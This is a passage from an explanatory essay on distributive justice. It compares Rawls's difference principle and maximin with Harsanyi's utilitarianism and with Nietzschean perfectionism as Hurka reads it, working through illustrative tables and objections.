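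The difference principle also applies only to what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, such as the constitution, the system of property and the tax laws. It does not apply to how parents divide their attention among their children.

Finally, it compares positions, not named people. Derek Parfit, in an appendix written with Broome, imagined three possible constitutions for India in 1800, with these shares:

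| Constitution | Indians | British |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 140 |

The difference principle selects constitution 3, where the lowest share is 115. The Indians, who have that share, could object that they would be better off under constitution 2. Rawls answers that the British, who would be worst off under constitution 2, would have only 110. He thinks justice should be concerned with the lowest position, whoever occupies it.

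### What the difference principle measures

Rawls is concerned with shares of primary goods, which people need as citizens whatever else they want from life. He lists five kinds: basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers of offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, such as the public recognition that all citizens have equal rights. When everyone has the same liberties and fair opportunities, the least advantaged are the people with the lowest lifetime prospects of income and wealth.

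Suppose Ann earns 20 and has a well-being level of 12, while Bob earns 30 but suffers from depression and has a well-being level of 6. A tax reform could help people in Ann's position or people in Bob's. Maximin applied to well-being favors Bob, while the difference principle, which compares primary goods such as income, favors Ann. A utilitarian has to find out which of them would gain more well-being from the reform. Rawls accepts that primary goods do not measure how well someone's life is going. He uses them because citizens disagree about what makes a life good, and because anyone can check who has which rights and how much income.

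The contrast between Rawls and the utilitarians is therefore about what to measure as well as how to combine the measurements:

| | Average over everyone | Look to the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Utilitarianism | Maximin applied to well-being |
| Primary goods | Highest average share | Difference principle |

The difference principle departs from utilitarianism both in what it measures and in how it combines people's shares. An argument for it might succeed only because well-being is the wrong thing for governments to measure, which would not show that they should judge a society by its worst-off members. To isolate the question of how shares should be combined, Rawls later compared the difference principle with a rival he called restricted utility. This rival keeps his equal liberties and fair opportunities but replaces the difference principle with maximizing average utility while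 guaranteeing a social minimum. Rawls assumes for the comparison that utility rises in proportion to income and wealth, so the two principles differ only in how they combine people's shares.

### The choice behind the veil of ignorance

In Rawls's original position, people have to agree on principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know the general facts of economics and psychology but not their own talents, class, religion or aims. Each wants to do as well as possible, and none envies the others. None can reasonably expect more than an equal share of primary goods, and none has any reason to accept less, so they begin with equality. But they have no reason to reject inequalities that make everyone better off. Because equality is the starting point, those who would gain least from an inequality have something like a veto over it.

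These remarks suggest the two principles but do not prove that people would choose them over average utility. For that, Rawls turned in 1971 to the maximin rule. He does not recommend it for ordinary decisions, and thinks it reasonable only in a situation with three features:

- the person choosing has no reliable way to estimate probabilities;
- that person cares little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees;
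- the other options might lead to outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the original position has all of these features to a high degree. The veil hides the facts people would need to estimate their chances. The two principles guarantee equal liberty and a decent income, and people have little reason to risk these for more money. Maximizing average utility, however, might mean limiting the religious freedom of a small minority if this benefited a large majority, and anyone behind the veil could turn out to belong to the minority.

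Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacks the rule with an example. Someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which requires a flight the next day. The flight might crash, and nothing in New York could be as bad as that, so under maximin the person should take the dull job however safe flying may be. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Rawls can answer that the features he lists as favouring maximin are missing here, since we know a good deal about the risk of flying and the New York job is not satisfactory. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but argues that it does so only when maximizing expected utility would lead to the same choices or nearly the same.

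Suppose being a slave has a utility of 0, a decent life with secure liberties 95, and a rich life 100. One principle guarantees everyone the decent life. A second enslaves a fraction p of the population and makes everyone else rich. For someone with an equal chance of being anyone, the second principle has an expected utility of 100(1 − p), which is greater than 95 when p is below 5 percent. If one person in ten would be a slave, someone maximizing expected utility would agree with Rawls and choose the first principle. They would choose the second if only one in a hundred would be a slave, whereas Rawls would still choose the first.

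In his last account of the theory, published in 2001, Rawls wrote that the argument depends mainly on the other two features and only slightly on the lack of reliable probabilities. In the example this would be true if riches added nothing to a decent life, or if no chance of riches, however high, could make up for a risk of slavery. Rawls holds something close to the second view. He says that people's basic liberties and religious convictions are not negotiable, and that an advocate of average utility who denies this has reached an impasse with him. Taken strictly, the second view violates continuity, the condition in expected utility theory that changes in probability can offset any outcome, however bad.

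Arrow points out that a utilitarian could also give priority to liberty. If everyone ranks liberty above all other goods, a society that maximizes total satisfaction will maximize the sum of liberties before considering anything else. But that sum can rise when a few people lose their liberties and many others gain some, and Rawls wants to prevent this exchange.

The argument also supports the equal liberties far better than it supports the difference principle, as Rawls came to emphasize. Restricted utility protects the same liberties and includes a social minimum, so it too rules out intolerable outcomes such as slavery. Someone choosing between restricted utility and the difference principle only has to decide how far above a decent minimum the lowest income should be, and the maximin rule gives little help with that.

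### Equal chances

Harsanyi's impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone, and so prefers the society with the highest average utility. Rawls agrees that people who know nothing and must use probabilities should use equal ones, but he denies that they must use any. In his view a probability should rest on some evidence about the world, and people behind the veil don't know whether their society is a democracy or a theocracy, or what positions it contains. They also have to justify their choice to their descendants, whose rights will depend on it, and Rawls doubts that they could do so by assuming equal odds just because they lacked information.

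Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you are offered a free choice between two bets, one that pays $100 if candidate X wins an election and one that pays $100 if X loses. Whichever you pick, you are acting as if that result were at least as likely as the other. In the same way, he says, people who use the maximin rule act as if they were certain or almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, and they have no good reason to believe that.

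The first part of this is correct for people who satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, but it fits the maximin rule less well. Someone who follows the rule would rather have a certain $1 than either of the two bets, since each bet might pay nothing. If that person were maximizing expected winnings, these preferences would mean that X's chance of winning and X's chance of losing were both below 1 percent, which is impossible. No single set of odds matches the rule, so it cannot be a pessimistic estimate of the odds. Harsanyi would regard this as further proof that the rule is irrational, while Rawls could say that we should expect it of someone who declines to estimate odds at all.

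Harsanyi also argues that the appeal to descendants counts against maximin. If our ancestors had agreed to put the worst-off first, he says, everyone else could complain that a life-saving drug or an education had gone to someone who benefited from it far less than they would have.

The philosopher Michael Moehler reads the whole dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls as moral rather than as a technical disagreement about decision theory. Much in their exchange supports him. Harsanyi defends the assumption of equal chances partly as a way of expressing the "purely moral principle" that everyone's interests deserve the same weight, and no discovery about rational choice under ignorance could refute an assumption made on that ground. Rawls describes the people in the original position as trustees who may not gamble with the liberties of the free and equal citizens they represent. Harsanyi thus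 builds in a view of impartiality as counting each person's gains and losses equally, while Rawls builds in a view of it as finding terms that people in every position could accept. The technical issue still matters, because Rawls's 1971 argument fails if its choosers are irrational, but he could then look for a different argument that people should be able to accept their society's terms from the lowest position in it.

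### Reasons that do not use the rule

Rawls did so in 1974 and in later work. One of his reasons is that the difference principle requires less information than average utility. To apply the difference principle, a government has to identify the people with the lowest income and wealth and work out which policy would improve their position most. To apply average utility, it has to estimate how much well-being everyone gains or loses, and Rawls expects such estimates to cause disputes and mistrust. Harsanyi agrees that utilitarianism is vaguer in practice, and adds that the difficulty of forecasting a policy's effects makes it vaguer still. He does not think this is a defect, because real moral problems are complicated and a simple rule often resolves them wrongly. On his account, the vagueness comes from not knowing the facts, which is compatible with utilitarianism having one correct answer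 once the facts are known.

Rawls also defends maximin by appealing to what he calls the strains of commitment. A person who takes a gamble and loses may try to recover the loss, but people who agree on principles of justice have promised to live by them wherever they end up. Rawls thinks they should agree only to what they could honestly expect to honor. Under average utility, the poorest may have to accept lower prospects for their whole lives so that people who already have more can gain even more, and Rawls considers this an extreme demand. The better-off must give up some gains under the difference principle, but they remain better off than everyone else.

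Maximin can still require large sacrifices, such as two people giving up 990 each so that a third, who would otherwise be the worst-off, can have 1 more. Whether the two have a weaker complaint than the third person would have depends on whether complaints are measured by how badly off people end up or by how much they lose, which is the original disagreement between maximin and maximizing the sum of welfare.

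Rawls's last book relies most on reciprocity, the idea that people who cooperate should all benefit. These invented figures show the incomes of two groups of equal size under three tax systems:

| Tax system | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference principle | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Restricted utility | 17 | 55 | 36 |

Equal division requires taxes so high that hardly anyone has a reason to train for or take on demanding work. Rawls imagines moving away from it by gradually reducing taxes on higher earners. At first both the more and the less advantaged gain. Once the less advantaged reach 20, further reductions help the more advantaged but make the less advantaged worse off, and Rawls says that reciprocity requires people to stop there.

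Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that this argument depends on the order of the steps. The tax systems are alternatives, and a society need not pass through one to reach another. Compared directly with equal division, restricted utility gives the less advantaged 7 more and the more advantaged 45 more. Moving from restricted utility to the difference principle then gives the less advantaged 3 more and the more advantaged 15 less, so that move does not benefit everyone either. There is a moral case for using equal division as the baseline, but none for considering high taxes before low ones. Otsuka argues that a natural repair of Rawls's argument supports restricted utility.

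Rawls also states the condition as a requirement that the better-off not have more than they would under some alternative that was better for the worse-off. This version does single out the difference principle, but it already gives priority to the worse-off, which the appeal to reciprocity was meant to justify. Otsuka thinks the difference principle can still be defended by a more personal kind of reciprocity, which takes account of whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. Both Rawls and the utilitarians ignore this comparison. In the example of the Indian constitutions, Rawls looked only at the lowest position and set aside the fact that the Indians themselves could have done better.

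### The counterexamples

The best-known objections to maximin as a moral criterion are cases in which a small benefit to the worst-off requires a very large loss to others. Harsanyi describes a doctor with two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while Patient B has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires treating B, because B is obviously less fortunate, while utilitarianism and common sense favor treating A, because the drug would do "much more good" for A.

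Which patient maximin treats depends on how we measure their positions. Suppose we measure well-being over whole lives, that A has had 40 units so far and would reach 80 if cured, and that B has had 38 and would reach 39. Treating A leads to (80, 38) and treating B to (40, 39), so maximin treats B, as Harsanyi says. But if B has also had 40 units so far, treating A leads to (80, 40) and treating B to (40, 41). The lowest level is then 40 in both, and leximin treats A. B's priority depends on whether B would have the worse life overall if both were left untreated. Having cancer is not enough, because A will also die without the drug.

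Harsanyi's next case avoids this complication. A society of two people has met everyone's material needs and has some resources left, which it cannot divide. It could use them to teach higher mathematics to A, who has exceptional talent and a consuming desire to learn, or to train B, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces, which would give him minor satisfaction. Maximin favors B. In a larger society, a treatment might slightly improve the condition of one person with a disability like B's but cost so much that many of the most gifted people would go without higher education. Maximin requires the society to fund the treatment, however many people lose their education and however much they wanted it.

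Arrow had published a similar case two years earlier. Some medical procedures might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and be so expensive that they reduced everyone else to poverty. Maximin would require society to provide these procedures as long as no one else became worse off than the patients.

Rawls suggests that passing over B because A would benefit more treats B merely as a means to other people's ends, which Kant forbade. Harsanyi finds this forced, because using people as a means involves using their bodies, abilities or perhaps property, and B loses none of these when resources that never belonged to him go to someone with a greater need. If refusing B did count as using him, refusing A, whose need is much more important, would use A even more. Harsanyi's objection seems right about the Kantian phrase, but it leaves open whether B has a stronger claim for some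 other reason.

### Rawls's replies

Rawls himself raised the most extreme version of the objection. It seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He replies that such choices do not arise in practice, because under equal liberty and fair opportunity the fortunes of rich and poor tend to rise together. If a change did bring the better-off a large gain at a very small cost to the poorest, the government could tax part of the gain and give it to the poorest, leaving them better off overall.

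This is a good answer when the benefit is money, but not when it is something one person cannot hand over to another. The mathematician cannot transfer part of his ability to the man who is learning to tie his shoelaces, and money may do nothing for a patient who is barely alive. Harsanyi and Arrow chose mostly cases of this kind.

In 1974 Rawls replied to Harsanyi that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell doctors how to treat their patients or universities how to treat their students. In a postscript, Harsanyi calls this a "singularly inept defense". He argues that a health service has to decide whether to give priority to hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit greatly or to the most hopelessly ill, and that an education ministry faces a similar choice between groups of students. He asks how many people a decision would have to affect before different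 moral principles applied to it.

This argument is decisive against a distinction based only on numbers, but Rawls distinguishes between institutions that shape people's prospects from birth and decisions made within those institutions. That excludes the doctor with two patients, who is deciding within an institution, but a national health budget is much closer to an institution that shapes people's prospects, so the distinction does not answer objections based on larger cases.

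Rawls has to rely on primary goods to answer the counterexamples about people with severe disabilities or terminal illnesses. The difference principle identifies the least advantaged by their income and wealth, and Rawls assumes that everyone has the abilities needed to be a normal cooperating member of society. These people are therefore not the least advantaged in his sense, and the principle does not direct unlimited resources to them. The principle avoids the counterexamples only by leaving out the people they describe, which Sen made a central criticism of primary goods. A disabled person with an average income may be able to do far less with it than others can, and an index of income and wealth does not measure this difference. Maximin applied to well-being does take it into account, so it cannot avoid the counterexamples in this way.

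One of Harsanyi's examples, how much a society should save for future generations, undoubtedly concerns large-scale institutions. If technology keeps improving, later generations will be richer than the present one even without its savings, so any saving takes resources from a poorer group to benefit richer ones. The difference principle would forbid it. Rawls rejects this conclusion and handles saving separately, by assuming that the people in the original position, who are otherwise concerned only with themselves, care about their descendants. Harsanyi considers this assumption ad hoc.

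Utilitarians have the opposite difficulty. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey calculated in 1928 that maximizing total utility over time could require a society to save much more than half of its income. Harsanyi agrees that this is unacceptable, but he keeps the principle and revises the estimates of utility. He argues that new technology may make today's investments useless, as railways did to canals. Extra income also adds less to people's satisfaction when everyone else has it too, and inherited abundance can leave people without any serious purpose. If later generations would gain less from our savings than Ramsey supposed, maximizing total utility would require us to save less.

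## Nietzschean perfectionism: judging a society by its highest achievements

Nietzschean perfectionism ranks societies by their highest achievements, whereas maximin ranks them by the life of their worst-off member. It also measures human excellence instead of well-being. The view takes its name from the nineteenth-century German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, though philosophers disagree about whether he held it.

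### What Nietzsche wrote

The main text is Nietzsche's early essay *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874). In its sixth section he considers the proposition that mankind's only task is to keep producing individual great men. He thinks people find this harder to accept than to see.

Nietzsche argues first from biology. The goal of any plant or animal species, he says, lies in the rare higher individual that points toward a higher species, not in the mass of its members or their well-being. Human beings can become aware of this goal, so he thinks they should create the conditions in which great people, meaning philosophers, artists and saints, appear. He contrasts this with the utilitarian goal of "the happiness of all or of the greatest number".

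In his other argument, Nietzsche considers the many people who would give their lives for a state but think it absurd for one person to live for another. If they must live for others, they want to live for as many as possible. He replies that it is just as absurd "to let number decide when value and significance are at issue". He says a person's life gets its highest value by serving "the rarest and most valuable exemplars" rather than the majority, whose members are individually the least valuable.

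The biological argument is weak. Facts about how a species develops do not establish what its members should aim for, and Nietzsche himself stopped believing that nature favors higher types. In his later works he held that natural selection works against them, as the philosopher Thomas Hurka points out in *Nietzsche: Perfectionist* (2007). The argument about numbers does not depend on biology. A utilitarian can reply that the sum counts the size of each gain as well as the number of people who gain, but enough small gains will still outweigh any single great one, which is what Nietzsche objects to.

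Nietzsche makes similar remarks in his later books. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he says that ordinary people "exist for service and general utility", and that a healthy aristocracy accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of countless people, who must become slaves and instruments for its sake.

Nietzsche also rejected well-being as a goal. Brian Leiter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, explains that Nietzsche took utilitarian happiness to mean "comfort and fashion" and thought that people who aimed at it became contemptible. Nietzsche thought great achievements require great suffering, though he did not consider suffering good in itself.

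### Rawls's strict and moderate versions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls quotes the passage about the most valuable exemplars to illustrate what he calls the principle of perfection. In the strict version, this is the only principle of justice, and it requires society to arrange its institutions and define people's duties to achieve as much excellence as possible in art, science and culture.

In the moderate version, which Rawls finds in Aristotle among others, excellence is one of several values that people weigh by judgment. The more weight a view gives to excellence, the more perfectionist it is. Someone who thinks that Greek philosophy and art justified Greek slavery, assuming slavery was necessary for them, gives excellence enormous weight. A milder perfectionist would redistribute income to meet the basic needs of the poor, even at the expense of culture. But once those needs are met,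 she would not cut spending on culture just to make the less fortunate happier. As a society grows richer, she gives excellence more weight relative to the satisfaction of desires.

Rawls argues that people behind the veil of ignorance would reject both versions. They know that they may have religious, moral and cultural aims that they cannot put at risk, but they do not know what these aims are. They also have no shared standard of excellence. If they adopted one, it might rank their own religion or way of life low, and the state might restrict their liberty to promote something higher. Accepting primary goods as a measure carries no such risk, because this measure does not rank anyone's aims.

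The strict version also gives equal liberty little protection. Even if everyone had the same natural abilities, equal rights would produce the most excellence only if each further opportunity added less to a person's achievements than the one before. Rawls sees little reason to expect this of highly talented people, whose contribution may keep growing as they receive more. A society could then achieve the most by giving a few people far greater rights and resources than the rest.

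Rawls finds the moderate version of perfectionism harder to argue against. His main additional objection is that standards of excellence are too imprecise for politics. For example, people who cannot show that a sexual practice harms anyone or violates anyone's rights may call it degrading and try to ban it for that reason. Sheppard (1998), in *The Perfectionisms of John Rawls*, replies that Rawls gives little reason to think such standards must always fail in public life, especially since he accepts them in ordinary life. Rawls does say that one person's work is often unquestionably superior to another's.

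On his view, citizens may tax themselves to pay for an opera house if everyone who pays consents. But the state may not subsidize opera on the ground that it is intrinsically valuable, at a significant cost to people who get nothing in return. Such a subsidy is justified only if it helps to secure equal liberties or serves the long-term interests of the least advantaged.

Rawls's argument leaves open whether excellence is good and whether more of it would make a society better. He concedes that people behind the veil would choose differently if they already accepted a duty to promote knowledge and art, and a perfectionist can ask why they should not accept that duty. The argument does not support utilitarianism either, which Rawls thinks the same people would reject.

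### Hurka's reconstruction

Rawls describes the strict perfectionist as adding up the value of different achievements and maximizing the total. This does not fit the passage he quotes, in which Nietzsche tells people to live for the few and not the majority. Hurka's two-part reconstruction fits the passage better.

In *Perfectionism* (1993), Hurka counts close relationships as an objective good alongside knowledge and achievement. On his reading, Nietzsche's idea of excellence centers on power, which includes command over others but also the ability to carry out large and difficult projects. It depends on the extent of a person's goals (how much of the world they change and for how long) and their unity (how far the person organizes many different activities around one dominant aim).

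Hurka shows how someone could measure unity, without claiming that Nietzsche ever did so. Every goal that a person achieves gets one point, plus one point for each other goal that served as a means to it. Consider three people who each achieve seven goals:

| How the seven goals fit together | Points |
|---|---|
| No goal serves any other | 7 |
| Six goals each serve the seventh directly | 13 |
| Four goals serve two others, two each, and those two serve the seventh | 17 |

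In the last case, the four lowest goals get one point each, the two in the middle get three each, and the highest gets seven. One could also give extra points when the subordinate goals differ in kind, so that pulling the same lever ten times would count for less than doing ten different tasks.

This measure is definite, but whether it measures excellence is doubtful. Someone who organized a lifetime of varied activity around a worthless aim would score well. Hurka discusses a related difficulty with the founders of Christian morality, which Nietzsche thought began as a revolt by resentful slaves. They changed the lives of millions of people for centuries, yet Nietzsche did not regard them as models of excellence. Hurka suggests that their achievement might count for less because it came from weakness, or because they aimed to hold back excellent people. Leiter doubts that unity is enough,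 since Immanuel Kant, whom Nietzsche despised, worked on a coherent project for many years.

The second part of the reconstruction concerns how to combine people's levels of excellence. Hurka argues that Nietzsche judged a society by its few most perfect members, and calls this principle maximax, as the opposite of maximin. In its simplest form,

W = max(e1, e2, ..., en)

where e1 is the excellence of person 1, and so on. Hurka also considers leximax, which breaks ties by looking at the second-best person, but thinks that it fits Nietzsche less well, because Nietzsche seems to give the achievements of lesser people no value at all.

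Under maximax, as under utilitarianism, everyone has the same ultimate goal. The most gifted should pursue it mostly by developing their own powers, while everyone else should sacrifice their own development to help the gifted. Hurka thinks this explains why Nietzsche praises selfishness in some people and condemns it in others. But Katsafanas (2009), in a review of *Nietzsche and Morality*, finds that Hurka's essay doesn't explain why anyone should care whether some other person's goals are unified and far-reaching.

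### Two separate departures from the sum of well-being

Maximax applied to excellence, like the difference principle, differs from utilitarianism in both what it measures and how it combines the measurements. Suppose a town of three people can spend its budget in one of four ways, with the invented results below. Excellence has its own scale, so 10 units of it are not equal to 10 units of well-being.

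| Policy | Well-being | Total | Highest | Excellence | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable homes for all | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 20 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Luxury for one person | 5, 5, 40 | 50 | 40 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Music lessons for all | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | 12 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Long training for one composer | 6, 6, 8 | 20 | 8 | 0, 0, 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each combination of a measure and a rule selects a different policy:

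| | Add over everyone | Look to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Utilitarianism, as in Bentham and Sidgwick: comfortable homes | Maximax applied to well-being, which has no well-known defender: luxury for one person |
| Excellence | Perfectionism that sums, as in Rawls's strict version: music lessons | Nietzsche, as Hurka reads him: training for one composer |

In 1907 the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall came close to the view in the lower left. He held that each person's good counts as much as the similar good of anyone else, which is a principle for adding. But he thought that some people are capable of a higher life than others and that society may therefore give them more. Sheppard notes that Rashdall expected later generations to share in the benefits, as modern Europe benefited from an Athens that depended on slaves. Rashdall's total included pleasure as well as excellence,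 so he would have weighed the lessons against the comfortable homes.

Summing excellence favors equal lessons here because the composer, with three times the resources, achieves only two and a half times as much as each of the three would with lessons. If the composer could reach 35, the total would favor concentrating everything on one person, so summing excellence is not an egalitarian view. Maximax favors concentration whenever the composer would reach more than 10, even if the three people are equally talented and the town picks the composer at random.

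Some perfectionists reject both rules. The philosopher Will Kymlicka points out that someone can value excellence and still think it unfair to sacrifice one person's pursuit of it to increase the total. Such a person disagrees with utilitarians both about what makes a life good and about whether to maximize the total good.

Hurka thinks that maximax is far more tempting for excellence than for happiness. Many people judge a period of art by its masterpieces, but hardly anyone thinks that a society should make its happiest members as happy as possible. He finds a similar difference within a single life. Critics often think that an athlete's or artist's career is better if it ends soon after its peak, but nobody thinks that extra happy years make a life worse because they are less happy than earlier ones.

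This explains why the upper right of the table is empty, but it does not show that maximax is correct for excellence. When we judge a career by its peak, we are deciding how much to admire it. But a government that decides who gets an education is also deciding how other people's lives will go, and those lives may matter even if nobody would admire them.

### Higher pleasures

Mill's utilitarianism brings well-being closer to excellence. Bentham had said that the game of pushpin is as good as poetry if it gives equal pleasure. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. One pleasure is higher than another if all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer it, and far higher if they would not give it up for any quantity of the other. Mill thought that people who know both kinds prefer the pleasures of the intellect, imagination and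 moral feelings, and that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig.

A utilitarian who accepts this may choose the music lessons over the comfortable homes. How far she goes depends on how she applies Mill's test. If an hour of poetry counts for 20 times as much as an hour of pushpin, 21 hours of pushpin outweigh one of poetry. If no amount of pushpin can outweigh even a little poetry, she must rank societies by their higher pleasures first and use the lower ones only to break ties. Mill's remark about pleasures that people would not exchange for any quantity of others suggests the second approach, but he gives no formula.

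This difference affects whether "maximize total well-being" is a definite instruction. Bentham and Mill could agree on all the facts about who reads poetry and who plays games, add up everyone's well-being, and still disagree about which society has more of it. Neither has a definite criterion until he says what well-being is and how to weigh its parts.

Mill is still not a perfectionist in Nietzsche's sense. He values higher pleasures for what they add to the lives of those who enjoy them. If experienced judges preferred pushpin, it would be the higher pleasure, whereas a perfectionist could say that the judges had bad taste. Mill also adds up pleasures over everyone, so a thousand readers who enjoy a poem count for more than one reader who enjoys it as much. Counting higher pleasures moves the utilitarian toward the lower left of the table, where everyone's excellence counts.

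### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being who gains enormously more well-being from any sacrifice by other people than those people lose. A utilitarian seems committed to sacrificing everyone to it, so in this case maximizing total well-being would have much the same result as maximizing the well-being of the best-off individual.

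Suppose everyone starts at 10, as in distribution A, and person 3 gains 100 units for every unit the others give up. If each of the others gives up 9, the result is (1, 1, 1810). The total has risen from 30 to 1812, so the change is an improvement under utilitarianism as well as maximax. Utilitarians often say that each person counts for one and nobody for more than one. This guarantees that a unit of well-being counts equally whoever has it, but not that any particular person will end up with a decent share.

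The agreement depends on how much person 3 gains. If he gains only 0.9 units for each unit the others lose, the same sacrifice leads to (1, 1, 26.2). The total falls to 28.2, so the utilitarian rejects the change. Maximax still favors it, because the highest level rises from 10 to 26.2. A utilitarian gives everything to one person only if that person's gains exceed everyone else's combined losses, whereas maximax ignores those losses.

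No human is known to have anything like the utility monster's capacity for well-being, and money usually does less for the rich than for the poor. The monster also need not be excellent in any way. If it were merely a glutton who enjoys food intensely, a Nietzschean perfectionist would have no reason to feed it.

### Great work and small comforts

The case for perfectionism is easiest to see when the loss to other people is trivial. A government might have to choose between supporting a composer as great as Beethoven and installing slightly softer seats on trains. The composer will live unhappily, while ten million passengers will each gain 0.01 units of well-being, or 100,000 units in total. Many people would think that a society that chose the seats had lost something no number of soft seats could replace. It seems wrong to treat a great symphony as a large amount of what a soft seat provides.

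Nietzsche also had a practical reason to oppose a morality of comfort. Leiter argues on his behalf that people who grow up in a culture that treats suffering as bad and happiness as the aim of life may waste their talent on seeking pleasure and pitying themselves, even if no moral rule tells them to. Because this danger comes from the whole culture rather than the details of a theory, it would remain even if utilitarians let gifted people suffer for their art when this made their lives better overall.

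A utilitarian can accept this claim about what causes great art, if it is true, because great art affects well-being. The calculation about the train seats left out the composer's audience. If a billion people hear the music over two centuries and each gains 0.01 units, that adds 10 million units, a hundred times what the seats provide. In practice, a utilitarian will often have good reason to support the same artists and scientists as a perfectionist.

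The utilitarian and the perfectionist still disagree about why a great work matters. If a mediocre composer would please the same listeners slightly more, the utilitarian has to support the mediocre one, unless she follows Mill and gives the better music extra weight. If a fire destroyed the great composer's scores before anyone heard them, the utilitarian would say that writing them had achieved nothing beyond any satisfaction it gave the composer. A perfectionist can say that the composer had still done something magnificent. That is plausible, but it is much less plausible that the government should have let other people go without something important for a work nobody would hear.

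The example also depends on the comforts being small. If the money would otherwise protect ten million people from hunger, few would choose the composer. Rawls's moderate perfectionist can explain both judgments, because she puts basic needs ahead of culture and culture ahead of minor pleasures. The strict perfectionist has to choose the composer in both cases if this produces more excellence.

Maximax is harder still to defend. Suppose that one city has a composer at 100 and nobody else above 20, while another has five composers at 99. Maximax ranks the first city higher, since the other four composers in the second city add nothing. Someone who loves great music would surely prefer the second. Judging a society by its "few" most perfect members avoids this result, but the verdict can depend on how many people count as a few. Averaging the top five favors the second city, while counting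 only the top one favors the first. Hurka does not fix a number, and nothing in Nietzsche settles it.

### Did Nietzsche hold this view?

Rutherford (2018), in *Nietzsche as perfectionist*, argues that the main texts Hurka relies on do not support his reading. *Schopenhauer as Educator* depends on the idea that nature has a metaphysical goal of understanding itself, which great people fulfill, and Nietzsche later gave up this idea. Even in that essay, he asks each of us to promote the philosopher, artist and saint "within us and without us", so he does not ask most people to neglect their own development. Rutherford thinks the passage about aristocracies only describes how aristocrats see themselves. And when Nietzsche contrasts judging values by the good of the many with judging them by the good of the few, he does not say that everyone should side with the few.

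Rutherford also finds the theory foreign to Nietzsche's general outlook. Nietzsche holds that nature has no value in itself and that human beings create all values. He attacks moralities that require people to sacrifice themselves for others, yet maximax would require this of nearly everyone. Rutherford thinks Nietzsche was a different kind of perfectionist, one who admired individuals for setting their own ideal and trying to live up to it. Such an ideal cannot be the same for everybody.

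Hurka can reply with further passages, and Rutherford grants that his criticism of a few texts does not rule out support elsewhere. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche's hero praises people who give up their lives to prepare for a higher type of human being. In a late note, Nietzsche writes that a person's egoism is worth as much as the person, and that people in decline should take as little as possible from those who have turned out well. These passages suggest that Nietzsche ranked people and cared most about the highest, but they give much weaker support to the claim that he thought everyone had a duty to maximize the excellence of the best.

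Leiter considers maximax a good description of the pattern in Nietzsche's judgments, since Nietzsche condemns ordinary morality for holding back people like Goethe and Beethoven and shows little concern for what its removal would do to everyone else. But Leiter does not think Nietzsche offered a rule of conduct. He also reads Nietzsche as an anti-realist about value, someone who denies that there are objective facts about what is good. On this reading, Nietzsche has no objective ground for saying that utilitarians are mistaken. He has different values and hopes to change those of suitable readers.

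The American philosopher Stanley Cavell went further and denied that the famous passage is about living for other people at all. According to Patton's *Cavell and Rawls on the Conversation of Justice*, Cavell objected to the translation that Rawls used, which rendered Nietzsche's *Exemplare* as "specimens". Cavell preferred "exemplars", people who show us what we might become. He took Nietzsche to mean that "for each self there is a genius", a better self that each person has yet to reach. James Conant later defended a similar reading, in which great people matter because they can inspire everyone to live better.

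The page that follows the passage supports them. Nietzsche describes a person who sees something higher and more human above him, asks everyone to help him attain it, and promises to help others who feel the same. He also writes of a "higher self as yet still concealed" from the person who seeks it. But Hurka points out that Conant's quotation stops before Nietzsche dismisses the majority as the least valuable, and leaves out the comparison with plants and animals. In that comparison Nietzsche uses *Exemplare* for ordinary members of a species, so the word alone doesn't show that he meant inspiring models. Other scholars, including Vanessa Lemm, think he was concerned with the future of humanity as a whole and not mainly with individuals. The essay contains both a demand that people improve themselves and a low opinion of most people, and neither reading explains both equally well.

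If Cavell is right, the passage contains no criterion for distributing anything, and a utilitarian could accept its advice about how to live. If Rutherford is right, people have different ideals, and there may be no common scale for deciding whose achievement is the highest. In either case, Nietzsche no longer counts as the most famous supporter of the rule in the lower right of the table, but the rule itself does not change. Given a scale of excellence, it still favors training the composer over the three alternatives, and a utilitarian still has to explain why the town should build comfortable homes. The perfectionists utilitarians are most likely to meet in politics are moderates who want to protect some spending on art and science after everyone's basic needs are met. Their view does not depend on Nietzsche's authority, and the objections to maximax do not apply to it.

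## Deontological theories: distributions judged by rights, desert and claims

Utilitarians, perfectionists and people who put the worst-off first can all judge a distribution from a list of numbers, one for each person's well-being or excellence. Most deontologists think such a list leaves out much of what makes a distribution just or unjust. They also consider how people came to have what they have, what they deserve, what others owe them, or what objections each person could raise to the distribution.

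### Teleological and deontological theories

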